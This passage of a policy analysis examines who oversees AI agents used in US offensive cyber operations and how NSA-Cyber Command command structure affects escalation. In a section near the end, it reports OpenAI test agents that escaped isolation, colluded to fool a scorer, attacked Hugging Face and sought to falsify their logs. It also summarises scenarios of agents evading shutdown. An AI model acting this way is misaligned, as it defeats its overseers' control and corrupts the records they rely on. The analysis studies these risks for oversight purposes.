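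The memorandum's public text does not mention AI agents. It tells the center that runs the program to "utilize automation to streamline Program elements wherever appropriate", which probably refers to paperwork and review. A classified annex may go further. The requirement for written approval of every operation is still the clearest published rule requiring a human decision on any route to a cyber operation. The protection this gives depends on how much one approval can cover. The memorandum calls for standard templates for surveillance and effects operations, but does not prohibit a single proposal that combines the two. A director could sign one document that lets an agent enter a gang's server, study it and wipe it, with no second decision between the spying and the attack.

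Having two directors does not separate the two kinds of operation either, because each director can approve both kinds for their own department after coordinating with the other. Every operation therefore gets a second review, which the dual-hat does not provide, but neither director is responsible for defending an intelligence source. Sources are protected through deconfliction with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which the operating procedures must provide for. The memorandum went to NSA's director as well as to the defense secretary. Under the dual-hat, Rudd can give one answer for NSA and Cyber Command when a company proposes to wipe a server that either is using. Two leaders might give different answers, and the program's directors would then learn of a disagreement that now stays inside Fort Meade.

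The directors had until October 11, 2026, to write those procedures and have until February 2027 to send the White House a first report on the program. The program may start small. Bailey (2026), in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, expects executives at the companies with the most capacity to avoid operations with such poorly defined legal and operational risks, and Mayer Brown noted that the memorandum provides no new money. But AI agents could let a smaller firm with a few skilled employees and a good model propose many more operations than it could once have staffed. The two directors would then face the same surge in approvals as Cyber Command and would have to sign each one.

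## Who oversees AI-assisted operations

The president, the defense secretary and the officers under them approve cyber operations. Committees of Congress, a special court and two inspectors general check what these officials do. These overseers divide their work much as NSA and Cyber Command do, so an operation that begins as spying and ends as an attack changes overseers partway through.

### Who checks what

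The National Security Act requires the president to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including NSA's collection. No rule requires a notice for each network NSA enters, so members can understand a program well without knowing which companies it targets.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears from the government only when FISA applies, which it usually would not in the power company case.

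NSA's inspector general, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, investigates complaints, waste and breaches of the rules on Americans' data. Cyber Command falls under the Defense Department's inspector general, who can examine both organizations but also has to audit the rest of the department.

The armed services committees watch Cyber Command. Three sections of Title 10 set out what the defense secretary must tell them and the appropriations committees that fund the Pentagon:

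- Section 395 requires written notice within 48 hours after a "sensitive" military cyber operation.
- Section 396 requires quarterly summaries of the military's legal reviews of cyber weapons, and notice within 48 hours after anyone uses an approved one.
- Section 484 requires quarterly briefings on offensive and significant defensive operations, including clandestine ones.

An operation generally counts as sensitive if it is meant to cause a cyber effect against a terrorist organization or a country that US forces are not openly fighting. Planners must also have rated at least one of four risks as medium or high: harm beyond the target, intelligence gain or loss, political retaliation, or unintended detection. The secretary can add other operations to the category.

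The central dispute at Fort Meade affects congressional oversight through the rating for intelligence gain or loss. Under the dual-hat, the officer who proposes an attack also estimates the intelligence loss, and a low estimate may remove a reason to notify Congress within two days.

The table follows the earlier example of an AI agent inside a foreign power company. The last column is an inference from what the law requires, because the notices are secret.

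| What happens | Who hears of it | When | What they may not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's agent enters the network and reads the engineers' mail | Intelligence committees, perhaps as part of a larger program | No fixed deadline | The company's name; that military planners want the same access |
| Under a military order, the agent steals a password that opens the breakers | Armed services committees | At the next quarterly briefing | How NSA got in; which steps the agent chose for itself |
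| The agent cuts the power | Armed services committees | Within 48 hours, if the operation counts as sensitive | What NSA could have gone on reading |
| The agent strays into an American computer while collecting | NSA's inspector general and, if the breach is serious, the intelligence committees | After NSA notices and reports it | Whether Cyber Command's agents make the same mistake |

The password theft is the least visible stage because it causes no effect that would trigger a 48-hour notice. Legislators have worried about this kind of activity since at least 2009, when the House Intelligence Committee complained that the Pentagon labeled so much of its clandestine work as preparation for military operations that the distinction between such preparation and intelligence had lost nearly all meaning.

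Overlapping membership narrows the gap somewhat. House rules require the Intelligence Committee to include at least one member of the Armed Services Committee, and the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee are nonvoting members of the Senate's intelligence committee. These members could connect a program they heard about in one committee with an operation described in the other, if they recognized that both concerned the same network.

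AI agents make the notice rules harder to apply because planners rate each operation separately. If Cyber Command ran 200 agents a day against minor targets, its planners could honestly rate every operation as low risk. Congress might first hear of the campaign at a quarterly briefing, after as many as 18,000 operations.

It is also unclear when an AI model counts as a weapon. Malware built to wreck a relay plainly counts. A general-purpose model that summarizes reports and also opens a circuit breaker with a stolen password may not, and the control software it uses belongs to the power company. If the Pentagon's lawyers decide that nobody used a weapon, section 396 requires no notice. None of the three sections mentions AI, so a notice could accurately describe the target and the damage without revealing that an AI agent chose the route to the target.

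### One witness for two sets of committees

A shared leader could make these oversight gaps worse. The officer who runs both organizations has a large say in whether a proposed task goes forward as intelligence collection or as military preparation, and therefore in which committees hear about it. There is also no separate NSA director to tell the intelligence committees if Cyber Command takes over access to a target too early. The law requires an annual briefing for the defense committees on how the two organizations work together, but it does not require the same briefing for the intelligence committees.

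Supporters can answer that a shared leader gives Congress one person to blame. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's network, the head of Cyber Command could tell the armed services committees that NSA supplied a bad map, while a separate NSA director could tell the intelligence committees that Cyber Command misread it. Rudd leads both organizations and answers to both sets of committees, so he cannot shift the blame this way. Both Senate committees also questioned him before his confirmation, so each has his written commitments.

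The supporters' answer works once Congress knows that something has gone wrong, but it helps less with finding out. Each committee can question Rudd only about activities it has heard of, and neither can easily compare his answers to the two committees. A second leader would give Congress another source, but that wouldn't help if both leaders agreed to withhold the same information. The committees could learn more by questioning the shared leader together, using a single record of each operation from the first break-in to the final effect.

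### What the 2026 memorandum removed

The rules on AI changed in June 2026. President Biden had signed the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25) in October 2024. The framework published with it prohibited some uses of AI in national security, listed "high-impact" uses that needed extra scrutiny and set minimum practices for managing risk, according to the privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

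On June 5 Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Under the new memorandum, agencies must adopt frontier models quickly and buy from several suppliers. AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, where controllable means that people can monitor and correct them. Agencies may not use AI for unlawful surveillance, censorship or ideological bias, and commanders and agency heads are responsible for obeying these limits.

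EPIC objected that Trump gave agencies little guidance on how to protect rights and put nothing in the old framework's place. It also criticized the memorandum's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States also have constitutional and privacy rights.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging military technology, took a milder view. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations article written with Nguyen, he found more continuity than change, since Biden's memorandum also stressed human responsibility. He worried that officials might not follow the text, and wrote that a system of human accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks.

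Horowitz and EPIC can both be right, because Horowitz was comparing principles and EPIC was comparing procedures. For oversight of NSA and Cyber Command, the procedures matter more. Before the new memorandum, an inspector general could ask whether an agent's task was on the high-impact list and whether the staff had done the required risk assessment. Now an inspector general can ask only whether a commander took responsibility, and the commander will nearly always say yes.

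The administration argues that Biden's rules "imposed undue bureaucracy" and kept good tools from the people who needed them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the new framework as preserving clear lines of accountability, from elected leaders down to operators. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that generally favors AI regulation, welcomes the plan for updated military policies and more technical staff. Commanders can act quickly and remain accountable if they know the rules and someone checks that they follow them.

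The evidence on that last condition is discouraging. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), an October NPR story, describes a GAO audit that found Pentagon AI projects did not always closely follow the department's own guidelines. The projects GAO examined included target-recognition weapons, so the finding may not apply to Fort Meade. But it suggests that the chain of command does not enforce AI rules by itself.

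### The NSA director's new tasks

Trump's memorandum gives the NSA director a part in several jobs, with deadlines 90 or 120 days after signing:

- By September 3, help White House officials plan enough secure computing power for national security work, including a range for testing AI.
- By October 3, form partnerships through NSA's AI Security Center to protect American companies' models from theft and copying. These can include joint attacks on the companies' own systems to find weak points.
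- By October 3, start exchanges through which agencies can share data and models.
- By October 3, draft a joint strategy for managing AI risk, with baseline security practices.
- By October 3, submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security.

The executive order on frontier models issued the same month also directs NSA to maintain classified benchmarks. Companies can decline to give the government early access, but they cannot opt out of this part of NSA's oversight, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

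The memorandum called for a classified annex by September 3, and White House officials review NSA's testing methods before any publication. The White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body whose secretariat NSA provides, were to issue a new policy on governing AI in national security systems by the same date. That policy could restore some of the procedures in NSM-25, since the memorandum requires it to cover reporting. No public announcement seems to have confirmed that any of these documents is finished, so it is hard to tell from outside whether the agencies met the deadlines.

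### The same leader tests the models and uses them

NSA will write the tests for models that Cyber Command uses in attacks, and one officer, Rudd, leads both. If NSA's testers found that a model acted outside its limits in one run out of fifty, and Cyber Command had an operation planned for the following week and no equally good model, Rudd could accept the risk, postpone the operation or ask for more tests. No one at Fort Meade could overrule him. Congress would also be unlikely to learn of a bad score, because the benchmarks are classified and the notice laws do not require reporting it.

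NSA's work with the companies also creates a conflict of interest. Its testers are supposed to help the companies protect their models, but may learn of a flaw that would let an intruder manipulate a foreign organization's copy of the same model. NSA would then face the familiar choice between telling the maker and keeping the flaw secret.

NSA has faced a similar conflict over encryption. In 2013 the Snowden documents renewed suspicions that the agency had planted a weakness in Dual EC, a method for generating random numbers that NSA had promoted as a standard. The government's civilian standards body then advised against using it and later withdrew it. The 2013 review group recommended moving NSA's defensive branch into a separate agency within the Pentagon, but the government kept that work inside NSA.

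The main argument for keeping testers and users together is that expertise is scarce. To judge whether a model can break into a well-defended network, a tester has to know how such networks are defended and how real operators get in, and much of that knowledge is classified. Testers who work with operators also hear quickly when a model fails in the field. In his half of the Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, who was NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, wrote that testing of frontier models under Biden was voluntary and ran through a civilian standards body, and that the Trump administration has brought it in-house and made assurance a term of the contract. He called the new standard precise, but added that "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it".

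That is a good reason for NSA to build the tests, but a weaker one for the officer who leads both organizations to have the last word on whether a model has passed. The Pentagon already separates the two jobs for conventional weapons, where a testing office outside the armed services judges major programs. A similar office could review NSA's results before Cyber Command gives a model an offensive task, whether the organizations have one leader or two. Splitting the leadership would not be enough by itself, since NSA's own spies want the models too.

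### The gap in the autonomous weapons directive

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets the Pentagon's policy on weapons that choose their own targets. It requires designers to let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must go through realistic tests against an adversary that adapts. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask for further instructions. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and a similar group of three must approve them again before troops receive them.

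The directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". A new drone that picks out tanks by itself would need senior approval twice, but this policy would require neither approval for a cyber agent able to black out a city. The rules on authorizing each operation would still apply to the agent. The directive's rule about stopping or asking would suit an agent that finds no permitted route to its target, but no public Pentagon policy applies that rule to cyber agents.

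A drone design stays much the same for years, while operators may change a cyber tool the day before they use it, which is a reason to treat the two differently. Two rounds of senior review for every new version would make most cyber tools useless. But the directive requires a new review only when a change takes a weapon substantially outside what officials approved. The Pentagon could review an agent's general design and limits in the same way, and leave operators free to change the code it writes for each target.

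Trump's memorandum ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that, but did not say whether the update should cover cyber capabilities. A week later Sen. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the danger if the revision shortened testing or limited commanders' use of human judgment (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department had been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, which makes it hard for Congress to judge what a change would do.

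The update was still pending on July 24, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). No new version appears to have been public by early December, three months after the deadline. The department may have missed the deadline or issued a version it has not released. Until a new version is public, the exclusion in the 2023 text is the best available guide.

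Another policy, a Department of War instruction that took effect on July 15, 2026, partly fills the gap. It sets rules for testing "cyberspace effects and enabling capabilities", a category that includes cyber weapons, and creates a three-tiered structure to govern the tests (Department of War, 2026). The instruction is cleared for public release, unlike the restricted 2022 version it replaced. An agent built to attack networks would presumably need such tests. They would check whether the agent works, but they would not replace a decision by senior officials on whether the military should own it.

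Congress is considering its own rules. The Senate's fiscal 2027 defense bill has detailed provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, while the House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Another provision, U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, concerns notifying legislators when the Pentagon waives the directive. These notices would not cover AI agents in foreign networks as long as the directive excludes them, because the Pentagon would not need a waiver to use them.

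### Companies' contracts as a check

AI companies act as unofficial overseers when their contracts limit how the government may use their models. One such limit reportedly bars Mythos from processing Americans' data.

Such a term could be stricter than the law. An agent that reads a foreign power company's mail will eventually open a message from an American supplier. Under its existing rules, NSA can often keep such a message if it handles the American's identity properly. A complete bar would require the agent to skip the message or NSA to filter the mail first, and filtering is error-prone. Nobody has published the wording, so the bar may contain an exception for data collected by accident.

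Trump's memorandum weakens this kind of check. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can stop government personnel from using an AI system they depend on, or disable or degrade it. A company also cannot materially change the system without the government's knowledge and approval. These rules address the Pentagon's earlier fear that a supplier might cut off a model when the military needed it.

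The easiest way to meet that requirement is to run a copy of the model on government machines. The company can then no longer see or stop what the government does with it. Anthropic would have to rely on NSA's assurances about Americans' data, or on the engineers it has reportedly placed there. Secrecy rules would bar those engineers from telling their own managers about most of what they saw. They could complain to NSA's inspector general, so the contract might still help if it gave insiders a clear standard to cite.

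The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require anyone to tell Congress. A company could argue that a ban on domestic surveillance is consistent with the memorandum, which forbids unlawful surveillance. The dispute would then be over who decides what is lawful.

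Nguyen considers that question unresolved and thinks Congress should settle it by writing the surveillance ban and the accountability rules into law. Legislation seems a better foundation than private contracts, since another supplier may accept looser terms. Horowitz, with a different emphasis, asked what the country gains if the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic deprives it of a leading AI company, and warned that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets. If that happened, a company's refusal to sell would be one of the few checks left.

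### Eight proposed safeguards

The most specific public proposal for overseeing AI agents in offensive operations came in August 2026, after Trump created the program for private companies to hack foreign criminal groups. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* proposed eight safeguards for any use of AI in that program:

1. Test each AI system before use on secure, realistic copies of computer networks.
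2. Have senior officials certify that the system is fit for the work and political leaders certify that using it is appropriate. Notify Congress of each decision and the reasons, even when the answer is no.
3. Monitor the system in real time during testing and use.
4. Build in ways for trained operators to intervene, restrict the system or shut it down.
5. Keep detailed logs that nobody can alter.
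6. Limit targets to groups where the benefit of acting clearly outweighs the risk, including the risk of losing control of the AI.
7. Increase penalties for companies that break their contracts or act negligently or recklessly.
8. Require stricter reporting when an operation exceeds its limits, to Congress and, as far as possible, to the public.

The article justified this caution by citing the July break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents escaped their closed environment. An agent the government sends to attack a real target could do more damage if it escaped control, and could interfere with other American operations.

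The list was written for private companies, but most of it would suit Cyber Command. The new testing instruction may already cover part of the first safeguard, and Novotny's promise to keep humans in the loop is a looser version of the fourth. The third, fourth and fifth are harder to apply to spying. An operator can monitor or stop an agent only while connected to it, and each message that leaves the target's network could reveal the agent to defenders. An agent that hides for months may have to report rarely, so it would need instructions to stop by itself if it lost contact.

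The logs would be useful under either command structure. In the power company case, one continuous record would show when the agent stopped collecting and began preparing an attack, whose order it was following, and whether it stayed within its limits. Both inspectors general could read it. Under the dual-hat arrangement, someone outside Rudd's control would have to hold a copy. Otherwise, the officer responsible for the operation would also control the evidence about it.

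The article also proposed sending the certifications and the reports of exceeded limits to the defense, intelligence, justice, homeland security and foreign affairs committees. Today an operation's label largely determines which committees hear about it. If Congress adopted that rule for Cyber Command as well, the intelligence and armed services committees would both learn which agents the command had approved for attacks. But many more legislators and staff would know about secret capabilities, and an administration worried about leaks would certainly object. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the notices to the leaders of each committee, as it already allows for the most sensitive covert actions.

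## How command structure affects escalation

The owner of a network may discover an American intrusion long before Congress hears of it. If engineers at the foreign power company find the agent that NSA placed there during a diplomatic crisis, their government has to decide quickly whether the agent is there to spy or to start a blackout. If it fears a blackout, it may strike first, in cyberspace or with missiles. It will base its decision on what it can see in its own network, which does not show the American chain of command.

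### Spying and preparation for attack look alike

In international relations, a security dilemma arises when what one state does to protect itself frightens its rivals, and their response frightens it in turn. The political scientist Ben Buchanan applied this idea to hacking in three steps in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*. A government that wants to be able to damage a particular network has to break in long beforehand to study the system and fit its tools to it. Governments also break in to defend themselves. The NSA, for instance, got into computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned who their past victims and next targets were. Finally, the owner of an important network has reason to fear any intruder, because access that lets someone read files is often enough to wipe them. Two governments that want only protection can therefore alarm each other badly.

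Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, looked for signs that might help a defender tell spying from preparation for an attack. More traffic between hidden software and its controllers could mean that an attack is near, but ordinary spying can produce it too. The type of network is a better clue, since a power company's control system holds few secrets worth stealing. Even that can mislead, because some evidence suggests that the hackers who caused a blackout in Ukraine in 2015 began by spying and changed their aim later. The intruder can't offer much reassurance either, because it could promise only to read data and break that promise within seconds, and admitting to the intrusion would help the defender remove it.

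In a crisis, leaders are more likely to assume the worst about an intrusion. They already suspect the other side, they may be angry, and the specialists who know that intrusions are routine may not be in the room. Leaders who think a military network is about to fail also have a reason to use it while it works. In 1998, during tension with Iraq, the Pentagon found intruders in its logistics and communications networks, and a general on the Joint Staff worried that they could disrupt a deployment. The intruders were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

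The stakes are highest around nuclear weapons. Acton (2020) warned in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a nuclear-armed state could mistake spying for an attack on its deterrent. Fear of such an attack could also pressure the state to use its weapons before losing them.

### Would a visible split reassure a rival?

The 2013 review group saw a "pressing need to clarify the distinction between the combat and intelligence collection missions" (quoted in Lawfare's *To Split or Not to Split*). In principle, a split could also make that distinction clearer to foreign governments. If NSA only spied and Cyber Command only fought, a government that traced an intrusion to NSA could treat it as espionage. In *Cyber Espionage or Cyber Attack*, Brown (2015) wrote that states have generally tolerated espionage, but he thought hacking might be changing this.

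A rival would have good reasons to doubt the distinction between spying and attacking. Michael Hayden, who led NSA before Alexander, argued that the two differ in law and authority but not operationally or technically, according to The Cipher Brief's *Disentangling the NSA and Cyber Command*. The rival's engineers can examine only the technical side. A split would also leave NSA free to give Cyber Command its access to a network, so an AI agent reading a power company's email could be replaced a month later by one that opens its circuit breakers.

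Chinese military writers assume that spying can turn into attack. According to Buchanan and Cunningham, the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, from China's Academy of Military Science, described moving from one to the other as a matter of pressing a key. China also brought its main military units for cyber spying and cyber attack into one force in 2015 and 2016. It dissolved that force in 2024 but kept its military cyber units together. Given how it organizes its own hackers, China is unlikely to put much trust in a boundary between the NSA and Cyber Command, which are both based at Fort Meade.

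American officials do not give their rivals the benefit of the doubt either. After Russian hackers got into Pentagon systems in 2015, Carter said it could not be good to have anybody inside American networks, "whatever their motivation". In 2026 Rudd told senators that Chinese operators were trying to burrow into American infrastructure and "pre-position for attack", an argument that did not depend on which Chinese agency employed them.

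Other countries might see a split as a threat. PBS reported that the Defense Department wanted one partly because it saw NSA and the intelligence agencies as resistant to more aggressive cyberwarfare. In April 2019, Andrew Schoka called for an early split on similar grounds in War on the Rocks, blaming NSA's habits for Cyber Command's caution. A foreign analyst who read either account could reasonably conclude that the purpose of a split was to let Cyber Command attack more freely.

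A defender could tell whether NSA or Cyber Command had sent an intruder only if the two organizations used different tools, servers and habits. Congress's conditions for a split go a small way toward this by requiring Cyber Command to obtain its own tools. But NSA would lose some secrecy, because a defender who could recognize its tools could search for them everywhere. Cyber Command would also have an incentive to imitate NSA to look harmless.

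A promise to stay out of certain networks would be easier to judge. Chinese scholars have endorsed proposals for China and the United States to stay out of each other's nuclear command systems. Neither side could verify in advance that the other would comply, but any intrusion it discovered there would break the promise, whatever the intruder's purpose. The United States could make that promise whether or not one officer led both the NSA and Cyber Command.

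### Does constant contact keep the peace?

A government that expects constant intrusions may find any one of them less alarming. Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) developed a theory of stability along these lines in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*. They argue that rival states are in constant contact in cyberspace and compete there without crossing into armed conflict. Through what they call tacit bargaining, each side learns the limits without a formal agreement, by acting, watching the response and adjusting. On this theory, an American command helps establish the limits by continuing to act and leaves them unclear if it holds back. Cyber Command adopted much of this thinking in 2018 under the name "persistent engagement".

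James Miller and Neal Pollard, writing in Lawfare, doubted that the competition would stay inside cyberspace. Healey and Snyder (2026) went further in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, finding no self-correcting mechanism that would keep competition stable between rivals who disagree about the rules. They use the example of the 2016 US election, in which Putin interfered partly because he took the Panama Papers leak and the Olympic doping scandal for American operations against Russia, according to US intelligence agencies. His response outraged Washington, which intensified its own efforts.

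Healey and Snyder also point out that eight years of persistent engagement have brought no obvious drop in hostile activity, whereas Chinese theft of commercial secrets fell sharply after sustained political pressure from the Obama administration. This evidence is better suited to judging whether the strategy reduces hacking than whether it prevents war, since rivals can hack each other constantly without armed conflict. Healey and Snyder argue that great powers have avoided fighting each other directly for reasons other than persistent engagement, and that restraint in cyberspace may only reflect this general caution. If so, that restraint could end when relations worsen.

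Jon Lindsay, reviewing Buchanan's book in Nye, Kollars and colleagues (2018), *Roundtable 10-6*, is less worried. He thinks leaders may find cyber operations too provocative early in a crisis and less useful than ordinary weapons later. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, recommend asking under what conditions such operations cause escalation. This seems the most useful approach, because an operation that lets two governments release tension in a quiet year could start a fight in a crisis.

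### What the record and the wargames show

The evidence so far favors those who expect cyberattacks not to escalate. In a Cato Institute study of state cyber actions from 2000 to 2016, attacks neither provoked further attacks nor deterred them. Buchanan and Cunningham reported that Americans in survey experiments were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects.

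Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran a crisis wargame with 580 players. They varied whether a team had a cyber weapon against its rival's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable to one. Teams that knew they were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons, although vulnerability encouraged some to delegate or automate launch decisions. The greater danger came from teams confident in their own cyber weapon, because they were drawn to more aggressive attacks on the other side's forces.

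That finding matters for the dual-hat because an officer who has just seen NSA gain a valuable access may be the person most likely to overestimate what an attack through it would achieve. But a separate NSA director might be just as proud of the access.

The evidence is much thinner for a real crisis between major powers. When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote in 2020, the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed offensive cyber forces in the mid-2000s. Some scholars have argued that cyber operations can give leaders a way out of a crisis. Fischerkeller (2022), in *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Militarized Crises*, rejected that argument, even though he thinks everyday competition is stable. In the Institute for Defense Analyses version, he pointed out that researchers had not designed the simulations and surveys to test it.

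### Faster decisions

AI can help detect intrusions and respond to them faster. Faster detection may be helpful, since finding an intruder on Monday instead of Thursday gives leaders three more days to learn who sent it and why. But the speed is dangerous if leaders use it to retaliate sooner or let software retaliate on its own.

Leaders may also ask language models what to do. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an early experiment in which models ran eight simulated countries. All five models tested showed some escalation. Those models are now obsolete, but later studies have not resolved the concern about escalation.

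Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 400 expert-written scenarios in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave significantly more escalatory advice than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95 percent of the games. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence.

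These games do not show that a model advising a human officer would cause a war, because the models were playing leaders without real consequences, and a person can reject bad advice. But the 2025 results suggest that changing the model can change the advice, which matters to a command whose first AI chief wanted operators to switch freely between vendors. Before using a model for advice in a crisis, the command should know how readily that model recommends force.

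A shared leader allows faster action, which supporters count as a main advantage of the dual-hat. Speed is valuable for expelling an intruder from American networks, but much less valuable for a counterattack that may be based on a misreading. Some delay is worthwhile when deciding whether to strike a nuclear power over an ambiguous intrusion.

Under the dual-hat, one officer is responsible for both NSA, which helps determine what foreign hackers intend, and Cyber Command, which proposes how to respond. Appointing two leaders would separate these responsibilities. A separate NSA director could tell the defense secretary that an intruder was behaving as NSA's own hackers might when spying. That advice would help only if the rules required someone to wait for it before a counterattack. Requiring an official outside both organizations to approve any counterattack would provide much of the same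 protection under one leader.

The officer's background may matter as much as the structure. Healey and Snyder noted that Rudd came from special operations, while his predecessors came from signals intelligence, and suggested that special operations officers have a stronger bias for action. They do not cite an operation in which this made a difference. Under the dual-hat, one officer's instincts influence both organizations, while with two leaders a president could pair a bold commander with a cautious NSA director. But if Schoka is right that NSA's habits restrain Cyber Command, a split would weaken that restraint, and the separate NSA director would have a veto mainly when the command needed NSA's help.

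### Agents that exceed their orders

The best evidence that AI agents can carry out an attack nobody ordered comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, and some had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. Agents found a way to leave messages for one another and began working together on ways to fool the automated scorer.

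Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI reviewing the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly took part. They recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined to help the group.

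The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators found disguised commands, all on a small scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they reviewed. The counts are approximate because the investigators had to rely heavily on AI tools to read so much material, and they warned that these tools were often unreliable.

In a government intrusion, NSA would presumably run fewer agents against a sensitive target than were used in this test, and watch them more closely. But the trouble at OpenAI began with an ordinary problem, a task the agents could not complete as intended. An agent ordered to reach a power company's breakers may also find no permitted route. If it goes through a military network instead, the government that catches it will probably assume Washington ordered the intrusion. American officials would struggle to prove otherwise, especially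 if the agent had altered its own records.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had described a more extreme version of this danger two months earlier. IAPS's *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* concerns systems that could attack well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. IAPS researchers extended recent trends, in which AI's ability at hacking tasks doubled about every eight months, and gave 2028 to 2030 as a reasonable guess for when such systems would be feasible. They called this method naive because the tests behind the trends may not represent real operations.

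The institute expects governments to keep restraining themselves to avoid undue escalation, but it describes two possible catastrophes whose likelihood it considers uncertain. In the first, cheaper attacks encourage governments to enter more of each other's military systems. An agent could then accidentally affect equipment connected to nuclear command, leaving leaders little time to calm the situation. In the second, operators lose control of agents that can obtain their own money and computing power, copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The researchers thought this unlikely with early systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fell well short of it, since the attack wound down after many of their runs ended and the company cut off their access.

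Command structure would make little difference once an AI agent had exceeded its orders. A single leader could order every NSA and Cyber Command agent to stop without consulting anyone. With separate leaders, the NSA director could refuse to let an agent with weak safeguards use the NSA's access to a network, which might prevent a few bad launches. After launch, technical limits and human approval of damaging steps matter more than command structure, and the president could require both under either arrangement. For high-risk attacks, IAPS recommended approval by senior officials and a written risk assessment.

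Washington would also need a quick way to explain a mistake. In 2020 the United States had a direct line to Moscow for cyber incidents, but only a general defense hotline and a cybercrime hotline with Beijing, according to Buchanan and Cunningham. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some Chinese officials have since privately raised the idea of arms control for AI. An agreement on how to report a runaway AI agent might be a practical first step, because each government would want to receive the other's warning.

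### Agents that collide

American operations can also expose one another. Suppose NSA's agent has been reading a foreign ministry's mail for a year when Cyber Command's agent arrives and sets off an alarm. The ministry investigates and finds both intrusions, which together may look more like preparation for war than either would alone. Or one agent might mistake the other for a foreign hacker and, in trying to remove it, damage the ministry's system.

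The number of possible clashes grows quickly as the NSA and Cyber Command put more AI agents in the same network. Two agents make only one pair that could clash. If each organization has ten agents, there are 190 pairs, of which 100 match an NSA agent with a Cyber Command agent and 90 are within the same organization. Who leads the two organizations affects how well they manage the 100 pairs that involve both. Each organization has to manage the 45 pairs among its own agents either way.

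Deconfliction is nevertheless the strongest escalation-related reason to prefer one leader. NSA and Cyber Command staff already share an operations floor, which Military Times' *Trump 2.0 and the fracture of US cyber power* (2025) credits with better communication and faster work. A shared leader can order both staffs to list every agent in one register and decide at once which agent should withdraw when two conflict. Two leaders could keep the floor and the register, but each might omit the most sensitive accesses, where a collision would do the most harm.

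The agents are unlikely to solve the problem themselves. During the Hugging Face incident they developed their own rules for sharing equipment, including claims of ownership and orders to hold or stop, but Wijk and colleagues found that coordination sometimes broke down into conflict. Checking the register before any agent enters a network would be safer. Foreign spies would want the register, since it would list American accesses all over the world. A system that disclosed only whether a network was clear, and whom to call if it was not, would reveal less.

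One leader at Fort Meade would still cover only part of the government. The CIA and allied services may have agents in the same networks, and the private companies in Trump's August 2026 program could add more agents. Rudd does not command these organizations, so they would need a common system for checking with one another.

The private program also makes it harder for a defender to know who sent an intruder. Kollars, another reviewer in the roundtable, observed that skilled hackers move between government and private work. She thought the resulting uncertainty about whether a state was responsible might make governments more reluctant to retaliate. But a government that knows Washington now authorizes companies to hack may instead hold Washington responsible for any American agent it finds.
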